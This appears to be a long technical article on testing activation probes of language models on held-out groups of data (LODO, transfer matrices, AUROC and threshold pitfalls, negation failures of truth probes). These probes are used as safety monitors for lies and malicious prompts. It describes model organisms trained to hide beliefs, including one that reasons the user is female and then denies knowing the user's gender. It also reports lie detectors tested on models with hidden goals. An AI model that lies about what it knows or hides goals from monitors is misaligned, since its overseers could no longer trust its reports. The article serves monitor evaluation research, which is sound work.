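# Testing probes of language model internals on whole groups of unseen data

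## Probes, groups and held-out tests

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and predicts some property, such as whether a statement is false or a user's request is harmful. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers first built probes to find out which linguistic facts, such as parts of speech, a neural network represents. Safety researchers now also use them as monitors, which flag inputs or outputs of a running model. Probes suit this job because the model has already computed the activations, so running a probe takes very little extra compute.

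Testing a probe is harder than building one. Probes often score near-perfectly on examples drawn at random from the same pool as their training data, but much worse on a topic, dataset, prompt style or model version that was absent from training. A probe used as a monitor will run on plenty of text unlike its training data, so the second score seems more relevant. People disagree about how to measure it and how high it should be before anyone relies on the probe.

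### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it:

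new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves and combines information across tokens. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which most probes take as input. Because attention carries information forward, the last token's vector can hold information about the whole sentence.

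Anyone building a probe has to pick a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They swapped activations between a prompt about a true statement and one about a false statement, and looked for places where the swap changed whether the model labeled the statement true or false. One such place was the end of the statement, and they recorded the activation over its closing punctuation mark. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, recorded the activation at the last token of the user's message, in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of token can greatly affect accuracy. When Fomin moved the probe a few tokens later, to just before the model's reply, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on one dataset absent from training and fell from 71% to 29% on another.

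### Training a linear probe

Suppose the aim is to detect false statements. The researcher collects statements and labels each one, y = 1 for false and y = 0 for true. The model then processes each statement, with its own weights fixed, and the researcher stores the vector h from the chosen layer and token. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of h, together forming a vector w, plus a single number b. Its score for a statement is

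s = w·h + b

that is, multiply each entry of h by its weight, add up the products, and add b. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit w and b, turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and adjusts the weights to make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible over the training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. The last step is to choose a threshold, above which the probe raises a flag.

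An even simpler probe, called difference-in-means, uses as w the difference between the average vector of the true statements and that of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark favoured this probe, arguing that logistic regression can tilt its direction away from the one that represents truth to cancel out another feature that overlaps with it. In the larger models they tested, the two kinds of probe generalised about equally well.

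Both recipes assume that the property corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds for some concepts but not others. Some probes avoid the assumption by using a small neural network in place of w·h + b.

Training text is called on-policy if the probed model wrote it and off-policy otherwise, terms borrowed from reinforcement learning. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses one dataset of each kind: an archive of emails for a spam probe (off-policy) and an honesty benchmark run on Llama-3.3-70B for an honesty probe (on-policy). Off-policy text is easier to get, but a monitor of a model's outputs will process only on-policy text.

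### Four things a probe might detect

Truth is a property of a statement, and Marks and Tegmark considered only plain factual statements, such as "Denver is in Vietnam". They left out insincere opinions and wrong answers given on request, but still could not separate "true" from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

Whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. If a model believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, it would be mistaken in saying so, but it would not be lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses this distinction, defining accuracy as the match between a model's beliefs and the facts, and honesty as the match between its statements and its beliefs. "Belief" needs an operational definition here, and the common one is modest. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers correctly when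 asked in the ordinary way. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) varies honesty separately from truth by pairing the same easy true/false statements with system prompts that tell the model to answer honestly or to lie.

To study lies that the prompt doesn't ask for, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that there is something to detect. These are easy to get wrong. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to represent the sky as green, or may have learned to say so by reflex, and neither is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 model organisms whose written reasoning shows the belief. One of them writes in its reasoning that the user is female,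 translates the user's sentence into French with feminine endings, and then denies having any information about the user's gender.

Harmfulness is a property of the request, regardless of how the model responds. Fomin's definition covers direct requests for restricted content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), instructions concealed in documents the model processes, and attempts to extract hidden system information.

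Refusal is an action the model is about to take. It overlaps heavily with harmfulness, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, each has its own direction in activation space. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. So a probe trained on refused versus answered requests is a refusal probe, even if its builder calls it a harm detector.

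### AUROC, recall and thresholds

Reports on probes rely mostly on two metrics. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag a given share of negatives, often 1%.

One example is a probe for false statements, used with nine statements about cities. The four false statements are the positives, and the five true ones are the negatives.

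| Test statements | Scores, false | Scores, true | AUROC | Flagged above −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0.95 | 4 of 4 false, 1 of 5 true |
| Animals | 9, 8, 7, 5 | 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.95 | 4 of 4 false, 5 of 5 true |

The cities group has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a false and a true statement. The false statement scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold of −0.5 flags all four false statements and one of the five true ones, so recall is 100% at a 20% false-positive rate. Flagging no true statements requires a threshold above 1, which lowers recall to 75%.

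The animal scores are the city scores with 5 added to each, because something about text on animals moved them all up. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same, but at the old threshold the probe now flags everything. If the scores had shifted down by 5 instead, it would have flagged nothing. Such shifts matter for a monitor because it has to run at a threshold that somebody chose earlier, on other data.

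In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on statements from their own collection and tested it on 245 sentences that the language model OPT-6.7b had written. At the natural cut-off of 0.5, their classifier on the model's layer 28 was right 64% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.76. They then used 30% of the new sentences to reset the cut-off, to an average of 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

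A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-positive rates where monitors operate. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day produces 10,000 false alarms a day, so its operators can't loosen the threshold much. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests lie detectors on eight model organisms with hidden goals. One probe has a median AUROC of 0.91 but catches a median of 40% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Small errors in setting the threshold matter too. Cooney and colleagues re-ran the probe from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), which reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after correcting it they measured a recall of 73.2%.

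### Random splits and group-level holdouts

Azaria and Mitchell's collection is a good running example. It has 1,458 statements about cities (such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba"), 876 about inventions and 1,008 about animals, plus statements on three other topics. For most topics, they took a table of facts, wrote a true statement from one row, and made a false one by replacing the value with one from another row.

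A random split pools the 3,342 statements on cities, inventions and animals, then uses, say, 80% to train the probe and the other 20% to test it, so all three topics appear in both sets. The probe may even be trained on the true statement about Oranjestad and tested on the false one. A group-level holdout trains the probe on cities and inventions and tests it on animals, with no animal statements used in training or tuning. Tuning includes choosing the layer and threshold, so the test is no longer a pure holdout if someone resets the threshold on a sample of animal statements. Azaria and Mitchell held out each of their six topics in turn so that the classifier could not succeed by learning what distinguishes true statements within one topic.

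When the groups are datasets, the same rotation is called leave-one-dataset-out, or LODO. Researchers train a probe on all datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. For a transfer matrix, they instead train on a single group and test on every other group. Marks and Tegmark came close to this when they trained probes on 80% of one dataset, or of a matched pair, and tested them on the remaining 20% and on all of the other datasets.

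A group is any set of examples with a common origin, and four kinds come up again and again.

- A topic, such as animals.
- A dataset, which brings one team's sources, formatting and labelling habits along with its subject matter.
- A prompt family: prompts that share a template, instruction, persona or style. The city statements could appear bare, inside a quiz, or in the mouth of a fictional geography teacher.
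- A model version. Here the statements stay the same and the activations change, because the developer has updated the model. A frozen probe is one kept unchanged after the update; a refitted probe is one trained anew on the updated model.

A random split can still be the right choice. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, warns that random splits can give optimistic estimates but concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a monitor will only be used on statements about cities, a random split of city statements is a fair test of it, but few monitors are used on such a narrow range of inputs.

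### Why high accuracy need not mean the probe found the property

Before there were safety probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels parts of speech accurately has found grammar in the activations or has memorised which words are nouns. Their control task gives each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar can't help predict these tags, so they used accuracy on the control task to measure the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This difference in selectivity is a large part of why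 researchers prefer linear probes.

Later papers use simpler forms of the check. Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their true/false labels and found that training accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 62.5%, so their network could not simply memorise its training set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also includes control probes on shuffled labels. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the check's assumption that random labels cannot be encoded in the activations. The objection has some merit, because if a word's identity is easy to recover from a vector, so is a fixed tag assigned to that word.

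*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, raised broader criticisms. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences, which is a problem for anyone probing for lies. More fundamentally, a probe shows a correlation between activations and a label, but the model may never use that information. The label is also only as good as the dataset, which only imperfectly represents the task the researcher has in mind.

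Whether the model uses the information a probe finds matters less for a monitor than for science. Barez and colleagues note that a detector needs the information to be present in the activations, whether or not the model acts on it. But a monitor fails if its probe learns a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training groups but is not the property the probe is supposed to detect. Shortcuts arise easily. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's LODO test, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so for those eleven, any sign of which dataset a prompt came from also reveals its label. A probe can learn, for instance, to treat email formatting as evidence that a prompt is benign.

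Control tasks do not catch a probe that relies on a shortcut. Shuffling the labels destroys the shortcut along with the real signal, so even a probe that relies entirely on the shortcut can pass with excellent selectivity. A random split does not catch it either, because the shortcut works just as well on the test side. Catching it requires a test group in which the shortcut no longer predicts the property. Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text that was neither true nor false. The probe was accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, where likely text is nearly always true (a correlation of 0.95), so testing it on those statements alone would have suggested that it detected truth. It did worse than chance on datasets where the likelier text tends to be false, as with many statements containing "not".

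## What holding out a whole group measures

A good probe score can support three different claims, and researchers do not always make clear which one they mean:

- The property is decodable within a group. Some probe separates true from false statements about cities, say.
- One probe works across groups. The same weights do the job for cities, inventions and animals.
- This monitor, with its weights and threshold already fixed, will work on the next group that comes along.

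None of these implies the next. Suppose a model represents truth along a direction u in activation space for cities, and along directions v for inventions and w for animals, with all three perpendicular. A probe trained and tested on any single topic would be perfect. A probe pointing along u + v would get an AUROC of 1 on a random split of cities and inventions together, since each topic varies along only one of the two directions. On animals it would give true and false statements the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. Both u and v represent truth, so the probe isn't relying on a shortcut, but each does so only in its own topic, and no random split of those topics can reveal this limit.

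| Test | Trained on | Tested on | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of one group | Part of the group | The rest of it | The property is decodable in that group |
| Random split of pooled groups | Part of every group | The rest of every group | One probe fits the groups already collected |
| Transfer matrix | One group | Each other group | A probe from one group works on another |
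| LODO | All groups but one | The one left out | The training recipe works on a new group like these |
| Frozen monitor on fresh groups | Everything available earlier | Groups collected afterwards | This monitor will work on the next group |

LODO estimates how well a procedure for training monitors works on unseen datasets, though people often treat it as a direct test of a particular monitor. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial aimed largely at medical researchers, describe validation as estimating how a complete learning procedure performs on new data. With 17 datasets, LODO trains 17 probes, and the deployed monitor will usually be an eighteenth, trained on all the datasets. Testing that monitor requires data that its builders didn't have when they trained it.

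A probe may score low on a held-out group because it failed to transfer or because the group is hard for any probe. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing classifiers on new groups such as hospitals, cameras and regions, gives the example of a system that finds wheat heads in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the test region, the system will do worse there even if it trained on local photographs. The paper also examines classifiers that predict whether a pedestrian stopped by police in New York had a weapon. Performance differed widely between race groups and locations, but training on the groups and locations where it was worst didn't help, so a failure to transfer couldn't be the cause.

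A probe's score on a held-out group is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a second probe trained on that group. For example, a probe might score 0.70 on a dataset it has never seen. If a second probe, trained on other examples from that dataset, reaches 0.99, the property is decodable there and the original probe failed to detect it. If the second probe reaches only 0.72, the labels may be noisy or the activations may lack the information, and better transfer would barely improve the score. When labelled examples are scarce, Koh and colleagues suggest adding some of the new group to the usual training data and testing on the rest of the group.

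### How a random split gives away the label

Suppose a probe is trained on two datasets, one of 1,000 malicious attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password and one of 1,000 benign office emails. Suppose also that the activations contain two useful features, one that records email formatting and one that indicates malice itself but is right for only 80% of the prompts in any dataset. On a random split, the rule "anything that isn't an email is malicious" scores 100% and the malice feature scores 80%, so the probe will rely mostly on formatting.

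A third dataset in this example has 1,000 emails, half of which contain hidden instructions aimed at an AI assistant. The formatting rule labels them all benign, so it misses all 500 attacks and its accuracy falls to 50%, while the genuine sign is still right 80% of the time. The random split therefore exaggerated the formatting rule's accuracy and wrongly ranked it above the genuine sign.

The leak can also occur in datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. If 95% of a dataset's prompts are malicious, recognising the dataset gives the right label 95% of the time. With the dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists, giving every prompt the more common label in its source dataset would be right for about 90% of the 105,034 prompts. So 90% accuracy on a random split of this collection is no evidence that a probe has detected malice.

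Other fields have the same problem. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) examines probes that predict a language learner's proficiency from their writing. Learners often write in response to an exam prompt, so the topic of a text is strongly correlated with its level, and a probe can use topic as a stand-in for proficiency. The study therefore withheld one entire corpus at a time for testing. A probe can still learn the topic during training, but relying on it lowers the probe's score on the withheld corpus.

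A probe that relies on a shortcut scores worse only if the shortcut fails in the held-out group. In the toy case, the formatting rule would get a perfect score on a held-out second archive of harmless office emails. A shortcut that works in all the datasets will work in every round of LODO, so passing LODO shows at most that the probe does not depend on features found in only some of the datasets.

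### The LODO score and its neighbours

Let D₁, …, D_K be K datasets, let f₋ᵢ be a probe trained on all of them except Dᵢ, and let M be a metric such as accuracy or AUROC. The LODO score for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

and the usual summary is the average of the K scores. In a transfer matrix, each probe fᵢ trains on Dᵢ alone, and the entry in row i and column j is

Tᵢⱼ = M(fᵢ, Dⱼ)

The diagonal entries (i = j) need a random split within the dataset and show whether the property is decodable there. The other K(K − 1) entries show transfer between pairs of datasets. With six datasets, LODO gives six scores and the matrix gives 36.

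The matrix is more useful for diagnosis because it can show that two datasets transfer well to each other and badly to the rest, or that transfer works in only one direction. But each probe is trained on only one dataset, so the matrix's scores probably underestimate a monitor trained on all of them. In the example with directions u and v, the city probe fails on inventions and the invention probe fails on cities, although one probe can handle both. The matrix also has no row for a dataset whose prompts all have the same label, because a probe can't learn to separate malicious from benign prompts without examples of each. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one label, but LODO can still use them for training.

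Datasets that contain only one class are awkward as test sets because AUROC is undefined for them. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation on 29 datasets for detecting malicious prompts, and only seven contained both classes. On the nine malicious-only datasets, accuracy is just recall, and on the 13 benign-only ones, it is one minus the false-positive rate. A probe that flags every prompt would get 100% on the malicious-only datasets and 0% on the benign-only ones.

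How to average the scores depends on the claim. Weighting every dataset equally suits a claim about performance on a new dataset, while weighting by the number of prompts describes performance on the existing collection. David and colleagues chose the weighted average for accuracy because their datasets range from 25 to 15,000 prompts, and the smallest give very noisy scores. That is a fair reason, but a few large datasets then largely determine the result.

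A stricter design holds out a whole category, such as all the datasets of jailbreaks. When Fomin tried this, overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with LODO. Accuracy barely changed for most categories, but it fell sharply for direct harmful requests, a category with two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when only one was missing from training and 44.6% when both were, so the ordinary LODO score depended heavily on training on a similar dataset. Removing similar datasets can also raise accuracy. On LLMail, a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the two other datasets of hidden instructions were also removed from training.

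LODO suits a monitor that will face new examples of known kinds of attack, while holding out categories suits one that should catch new kinds. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an intermediate design within a single dataset. The dataset's short stories cover eight types of scenario, and each probe was trained on seven types and tested on the eighth.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one group. Fomin merged two datasets of password-extraction attempts because they shared a system prompt and an objective. If they had stayed separate, each would have been tested on a probe trained on the other, very similar dataset. An audit found that 10.5% of the collection was exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts. Copies of a held-out dataset's prompts can therefore remain in the training data, so the LODO scores for benign datasets may be a little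 too high.

### Choosing settings without the held-out group

Fomin's protocol comes from domain generalization, a branch of machine learning that aims to train classifiers that work on kinds of data they haven't seen. Its "domains" are groups of data, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that researchers were often vague about one step, which is how they chose their settings. Every training method has some, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and it is tempting to keep whichever ones score best on the held-out domain. They called this "not methodologically sound", since the domain is then no longer unseen. To measure the effect, they tested nine training methods on seven image datasets, hiding each domain in turn, and chose the settings in three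 ways:

- by accuracy on a random part of the training domains, kept back for the purpose;
- by holding out each training domain in turn and averaging the scores;
- by accuracy on examples from the test domain itself, which they called the oracle.

Choosing settings with the oracle raised accuracy by about two points on average over choosing them on the training domains, but some effects were much larger. In one dataset of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label in a way that changes between domains. On that dataset, a method called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% with settings chosen on the training domains and 70.2% with the oracle.

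For a probe, the settings include the layer, the token, the type of probe and the threshold. Fomin picked the layer and token for each of four language models by LODO accuracy, then reported LODO scores for those choices. The held-out groups were therefore used to choose the settings, but this probably inflated the scores only slightly, because one choice had to serve all 17 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of seven combinations of layer and token beat the default by only half a point. Choosing the best of the seven separately for each dataset would inflate the scores much more. By Fomin's figures, it would raise average accuracy from 80.6% to 85.8% without making any probe better on unseen prompts.

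Tuning a threshold on the held-out group leaks information about that group in the same way. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, and an operator facing a new dataset wouldn't know which to use. David and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 when they measured accuracy. They argued that tuning it on each held-out dataset would test the probe together with a calibrator that has access to data from that dataset. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate can hide this problem, because researchers often set the threshold using the negatives in the test group. The result then describes a monitor already recalibrated for that group.

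One clean alternative is to keep separate groups for tuning. Koh and colleagues did this when identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, using different cameras for training, tuning and testing. Few collections of probe data have groups to spare, but researchers can instead use nested cross-validation, which Baygin and colleagues describe. The researcher sets one group aside, runs LODO on the remaining groups to choose the settings, retrains on all the remaining groups, and only then scores the group set aside. Repeating this for 17 datasets and seven combinations of layer and token takes 17 × (16 × 7 + 1) = 1,921 fits. That would be infeasible for large neural networks, but a linear probe trains in minutes.

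The evidence is mixed on whether to choose settings by holding out groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got worse results that way than by using a random part of the data from the training domains, while Koh and colleagues found that tuning on unseen domains was as good or better. They suggest that the number of domains may matter, since most of their datasets have many more. Both methods are legitimate because neither uses the test group.

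### Why the number of groups limits certainty

Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30, because a second recording of the same person mostly repeats the first. Likewise, Fomin's 105,034 prompts come from 17 datasets, so the sample size for a claim about new datasets is 17.

Suppose K groups have n examples each. The uncertainty in the average score has two parts, roughly

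variance of the average ≈ (variance between groups)/K + (variance within groups)/(K × n)

More examples per group shrink only the second part, which is usually tiny already. Fomin reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the probe's LODO AUROC. An interval that narrow treats each prompt as independent evidence. It describes performance on those 17 datasets and doesn't indicate how well the probe would do on an eighteenth. David and colleagues' results show how much the choice of dataset matters. The standard deviation of their linear probe's AUROC was 0.0001 across folds in random five-fold cross-validation, but 0.164 across held-out datasets under LODO.

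In an invented example, a probe gets AUROCs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50 on six held-out datasets, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The standard error of the mean is 0.17/√6 ≈ 0.07. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, from the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the spread from only six values. The interval for the mean is therefore 0.80 ± 0.18, or 0.62 to 0.98.

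That is the uncertainty about the average over many future datasets. Someone about to deploy the probe cares about the next dataset, whose score will also vary around that average. The interval for a single new dataset is 0.80 ± 2.57 × 0.17 × √(1 + 1/6), which runs from about 0.33 to above the maximum score of 1. So, given the six results, the probe could do worse than chance on the next dataset. Testing on 24 datasets with the same spread would narrow the interval for the mean to about 0.73 to 0.87, but the interval for the next dataset would still start at 0.44. Testing on more datasets gives a better estimate of how much scores vary between them, but only a better probe can reduce that variation.

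These intervals are rough. AUROC can't exceed 1, and its values tend to bunch near the top with a tail of low scores, so the bell curve the calculation assumes fits them badly. The LODO scores also aren't independent, since any two of the probes share most of their training data.

Counting passes and failures avoids assuming a normal distribution. Suppose a probe passes on a dataset if it reaches an agreed score, and it passes on all 17 datasets. If its true failure rate on new datasets were p, the chance of 17 straight passes would be (1 − p)¹⁷. This drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 16%, so 17 passes are still consistent with a failure rate of roughly one in six. A single failure among the 17 raises the bound to 25%. Excluding a failure rate above 5% takes 59 passes in a row, twice as many datasets as David and colleagues had.

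Testing on held-out groups assumes that future groups resemble the ones sampled. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's formal version of this assumption, the domains are drawn at random from a "meta-distribution". This is plausible for wildlife cameras, since Koh and colleagues had 323 and could assign them at random to training and test. It is much less plausible for probe datasets, because researchers use the ones that are public and easy to process, and several may share an author, a template or a method of generation. Fomin warns that when datasets share a method, LODO understates how much performance will drop in deployment. Attackers make the assumption even less plausible, because they search for inputs that the monitor misses, and no sample of old datasets represents that search.

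Testing on held-out groups can also underestimate performance. Koh and colleagues deliberately selected datasets on which performance dropped, and they left out several realistic shifts, such as street scenes from new locations, because performance hardly changed. Their benchmark shows that large drops happen in practice, but not how common they are. A collection of unusually difficult attack datasets could likewise make a probe look worse than it would be on ordinary traffic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call assumptions of this kind untestable. That is true before deployment, but each new group that arrives afterward provides a partial check.

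### Pooled and per-group AUROC

To get a single AUROC from LODO, one can either calculate it within each held-out dataset and average the results, or pool the scores from all the datasets and calculate it once. Pooling is popular because it works for datasets with only one class, but it compares scores from different probes. f₋ᵢ scores a malicious prompt from dataset i, while f₋ⱼ scores a benign prompt from dataset j. Based on the dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists, the same probe would score both prompts in only about 2% of the pairs that a pooled AUROC compares.

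An extreme case shows how pooling scores across held-out datasets can go wrong. Suppose there are four datasets of 100 prompts, two all malicious and two all benign, and the activations contain no information. The best a probe can do is predict the share of malicious prompts in its training data. When a malicious dataset is held out, that share is 100 out of 300, so every prompt in the held-out dataset scores 1/3. When a benign dataset is held out, the share is 200 out of 300, so every prompt scores 2/3. Every benign prompt in the pool therefore scores higher than every malicious one, and the AUROC is 0, when it should be 0.5 for probes that have no information.

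Milder forms of this occur in practice. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, traced the problem to the same cause: a class over-represented in the test part is under-represented in training. In simulations on random data, they saw pooled AUROCs below 0.3. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) reports a smaller bias in a study of eye movements, where the pooled AUROC for telling native from non-native readers averaged 0.41 with shuffled labels and unbalanced folds.

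Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, as did David and colleagues, which removes this bias. Scores can still shift between probes for other reasons. One of the five probes that David and colleagues tested was a small neural network applied to every token of the user's message. Its AUROC averaged 0.844 within the seven datasets but was 0.747 when they pooled them. They report 0.998 for a random split, so the loss is 15 points with averaging and 25 with pooling. The extra ten points come from comparisons between examples in different datasets, not from worse ranking within each dataset. Pooling also changed the order of the probes. A probe that learns which tokens to attend to had the best average, 0.918, but came third when the datasets were pooled.

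Fomin's main result is a fall from 0.996 in random cross-validation to 0.912 under LODO. Both numbers pool scores from different probes. In random cross-validation, the probes train on nearly identical data, so their scores are comparable. Under LODO, removing a dataset can change a probe considerably, which can shift its scores relative to those of the other probes. Some of the 8.4-point drop may therefore come from these shifts rather than from a reduced ability to rank malicious prompts above benign ones.

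*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that per-group averages also have drawbacks, since they are noisy in small samples and undefined for folds that lack one of the classes. Its solution is to hold out one positive and one negative example together, so that a single classifier scores both. The same idea could work for whole groups, by holding out an all-malicious dataset and an all-benign one together and comparing them using one probe.

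More importantly, an average of per-group AUROCs doesn't reflect shifts in a single fixed probe's scores between groups, as when the threshold set on city statements flagged every animal statement. A pooled LODO score mixes this real problem with differences between the probes, which don't arise in a deployed monitor. Researchers can separate the two by reporting the AUROC for each held-out group, along with its recall and false-positive rate at a threshold chosen on the training groups.

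## Truth probes on unseen topics and datasets

The first tests of truth probes on unseen groups of data, in 2023, held out topics. Later tests held out negated sentences, datasets and conversation formats, and tests in 2026 held out whole kinds of truth and lying. Probes mostly work on new topics, but they fail much more badly when the form of the text or what counts as a lie changes.

### New topics

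In their topic holdouts, Azaria and Mitchell gave the classifier activations from one layer of OPT-6.7b or Llama-2-7B at a time. The table shows its accuracy at the best of the five layers they tried. The last column comes from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which rebuilt the experiment on LLaMA-30b, an older but larger model from Meta.

| Topic held out | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7B, layer 16 | LLaMA-30b, layer 56 |
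|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% | 83% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% | 79% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% | 73% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% | 77% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% | 82% |
| Average | 71% | 83% | 80% |

Guessing would get about 50%. The same classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, averaged 54%. OPT also averaged 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true. So OPT's activations contain something that helps on new topics and is hard to get from BERT's vectors or OPT's own answers.

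It is less clear why the probes did so much worse on some topics than others. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that OPT's training data contained plenty about cities and companies but not much about animals and elements. They avoided training on the test topic, so there is no probe both trained and tested on animals to compare with. The 61% on animals could reflect either poor transfer or a lack of information about animals in OPT.

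The LLaMA-30b figures are somewhat inflated because Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten probes for each topic and layer, and because they added a dataset about capitals that overlaps heavily with the one about cities.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on affirmative statements about the other topics scored between 37% and 41% on the negated facts, depending on the layer, and between 43% and 56% on the negated company statements. They next made the test much easier by adding the affirmative versions of the test statements, and negated statements about the other subject, to the training data. Accuracy rose only to 53–60% on facts and 57–63% on companies.

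A score of 37% is more informative than one of 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". A probe for "true and contains no negation" would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. To do reliably worse, a probe has to label true negated statements false and false ones true. A probe for a feature like "these words belong together" would do this, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without a "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest such a feature, which they call "close association".

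Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, seems well placed to avoid the problem, because it trains on statements paired with their negations and needs no labels. If p(x⁺) is the probe's output for a statement and p(x⁻) its output for the negation, CCS minimises the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller one towards 0. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does the rule "1 for a sentence without a negation, 0 for a sentence with one". Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes usually found that rule. At layer 56 they gave affirmative statements an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, and their accuracy was 57%. Burns and colleagues had tried to hide the grammatical form by normalising the two kinds of sentence separately, but this didn't work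 here.

Marks and Tegmark had more success by training on labelled statements together with their opposites. In Llama-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and statements with "smaller" separate along the opposite one. A probe trained on both sets can't rely on a feature that reverses in this way. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on both sets of number comparisons scored above 95% on statements about what Spanish words mean, with each of three training methods. Adding negated city statements to ordinary ones also helped, but mostly on other negated statements.

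They also tested whether the probes' directions affect the model's TRUE/FALSE answers. They added a direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from the activations of true ones, and measured how far the answers moved, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete swap. In Llama-2-13B, a difference-in-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. But the direction for likely versus unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it is poor at classifying statements as true or false. Moving the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

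Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. One, call it g, separates true statements from false ones whatever their form. The other, p, also separates them but reverses when the statement is negated. In the simplest version, true and false affirmative statements differ by g + p on average, and true and false negated statements by g − p. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements then points along g + p. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

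(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

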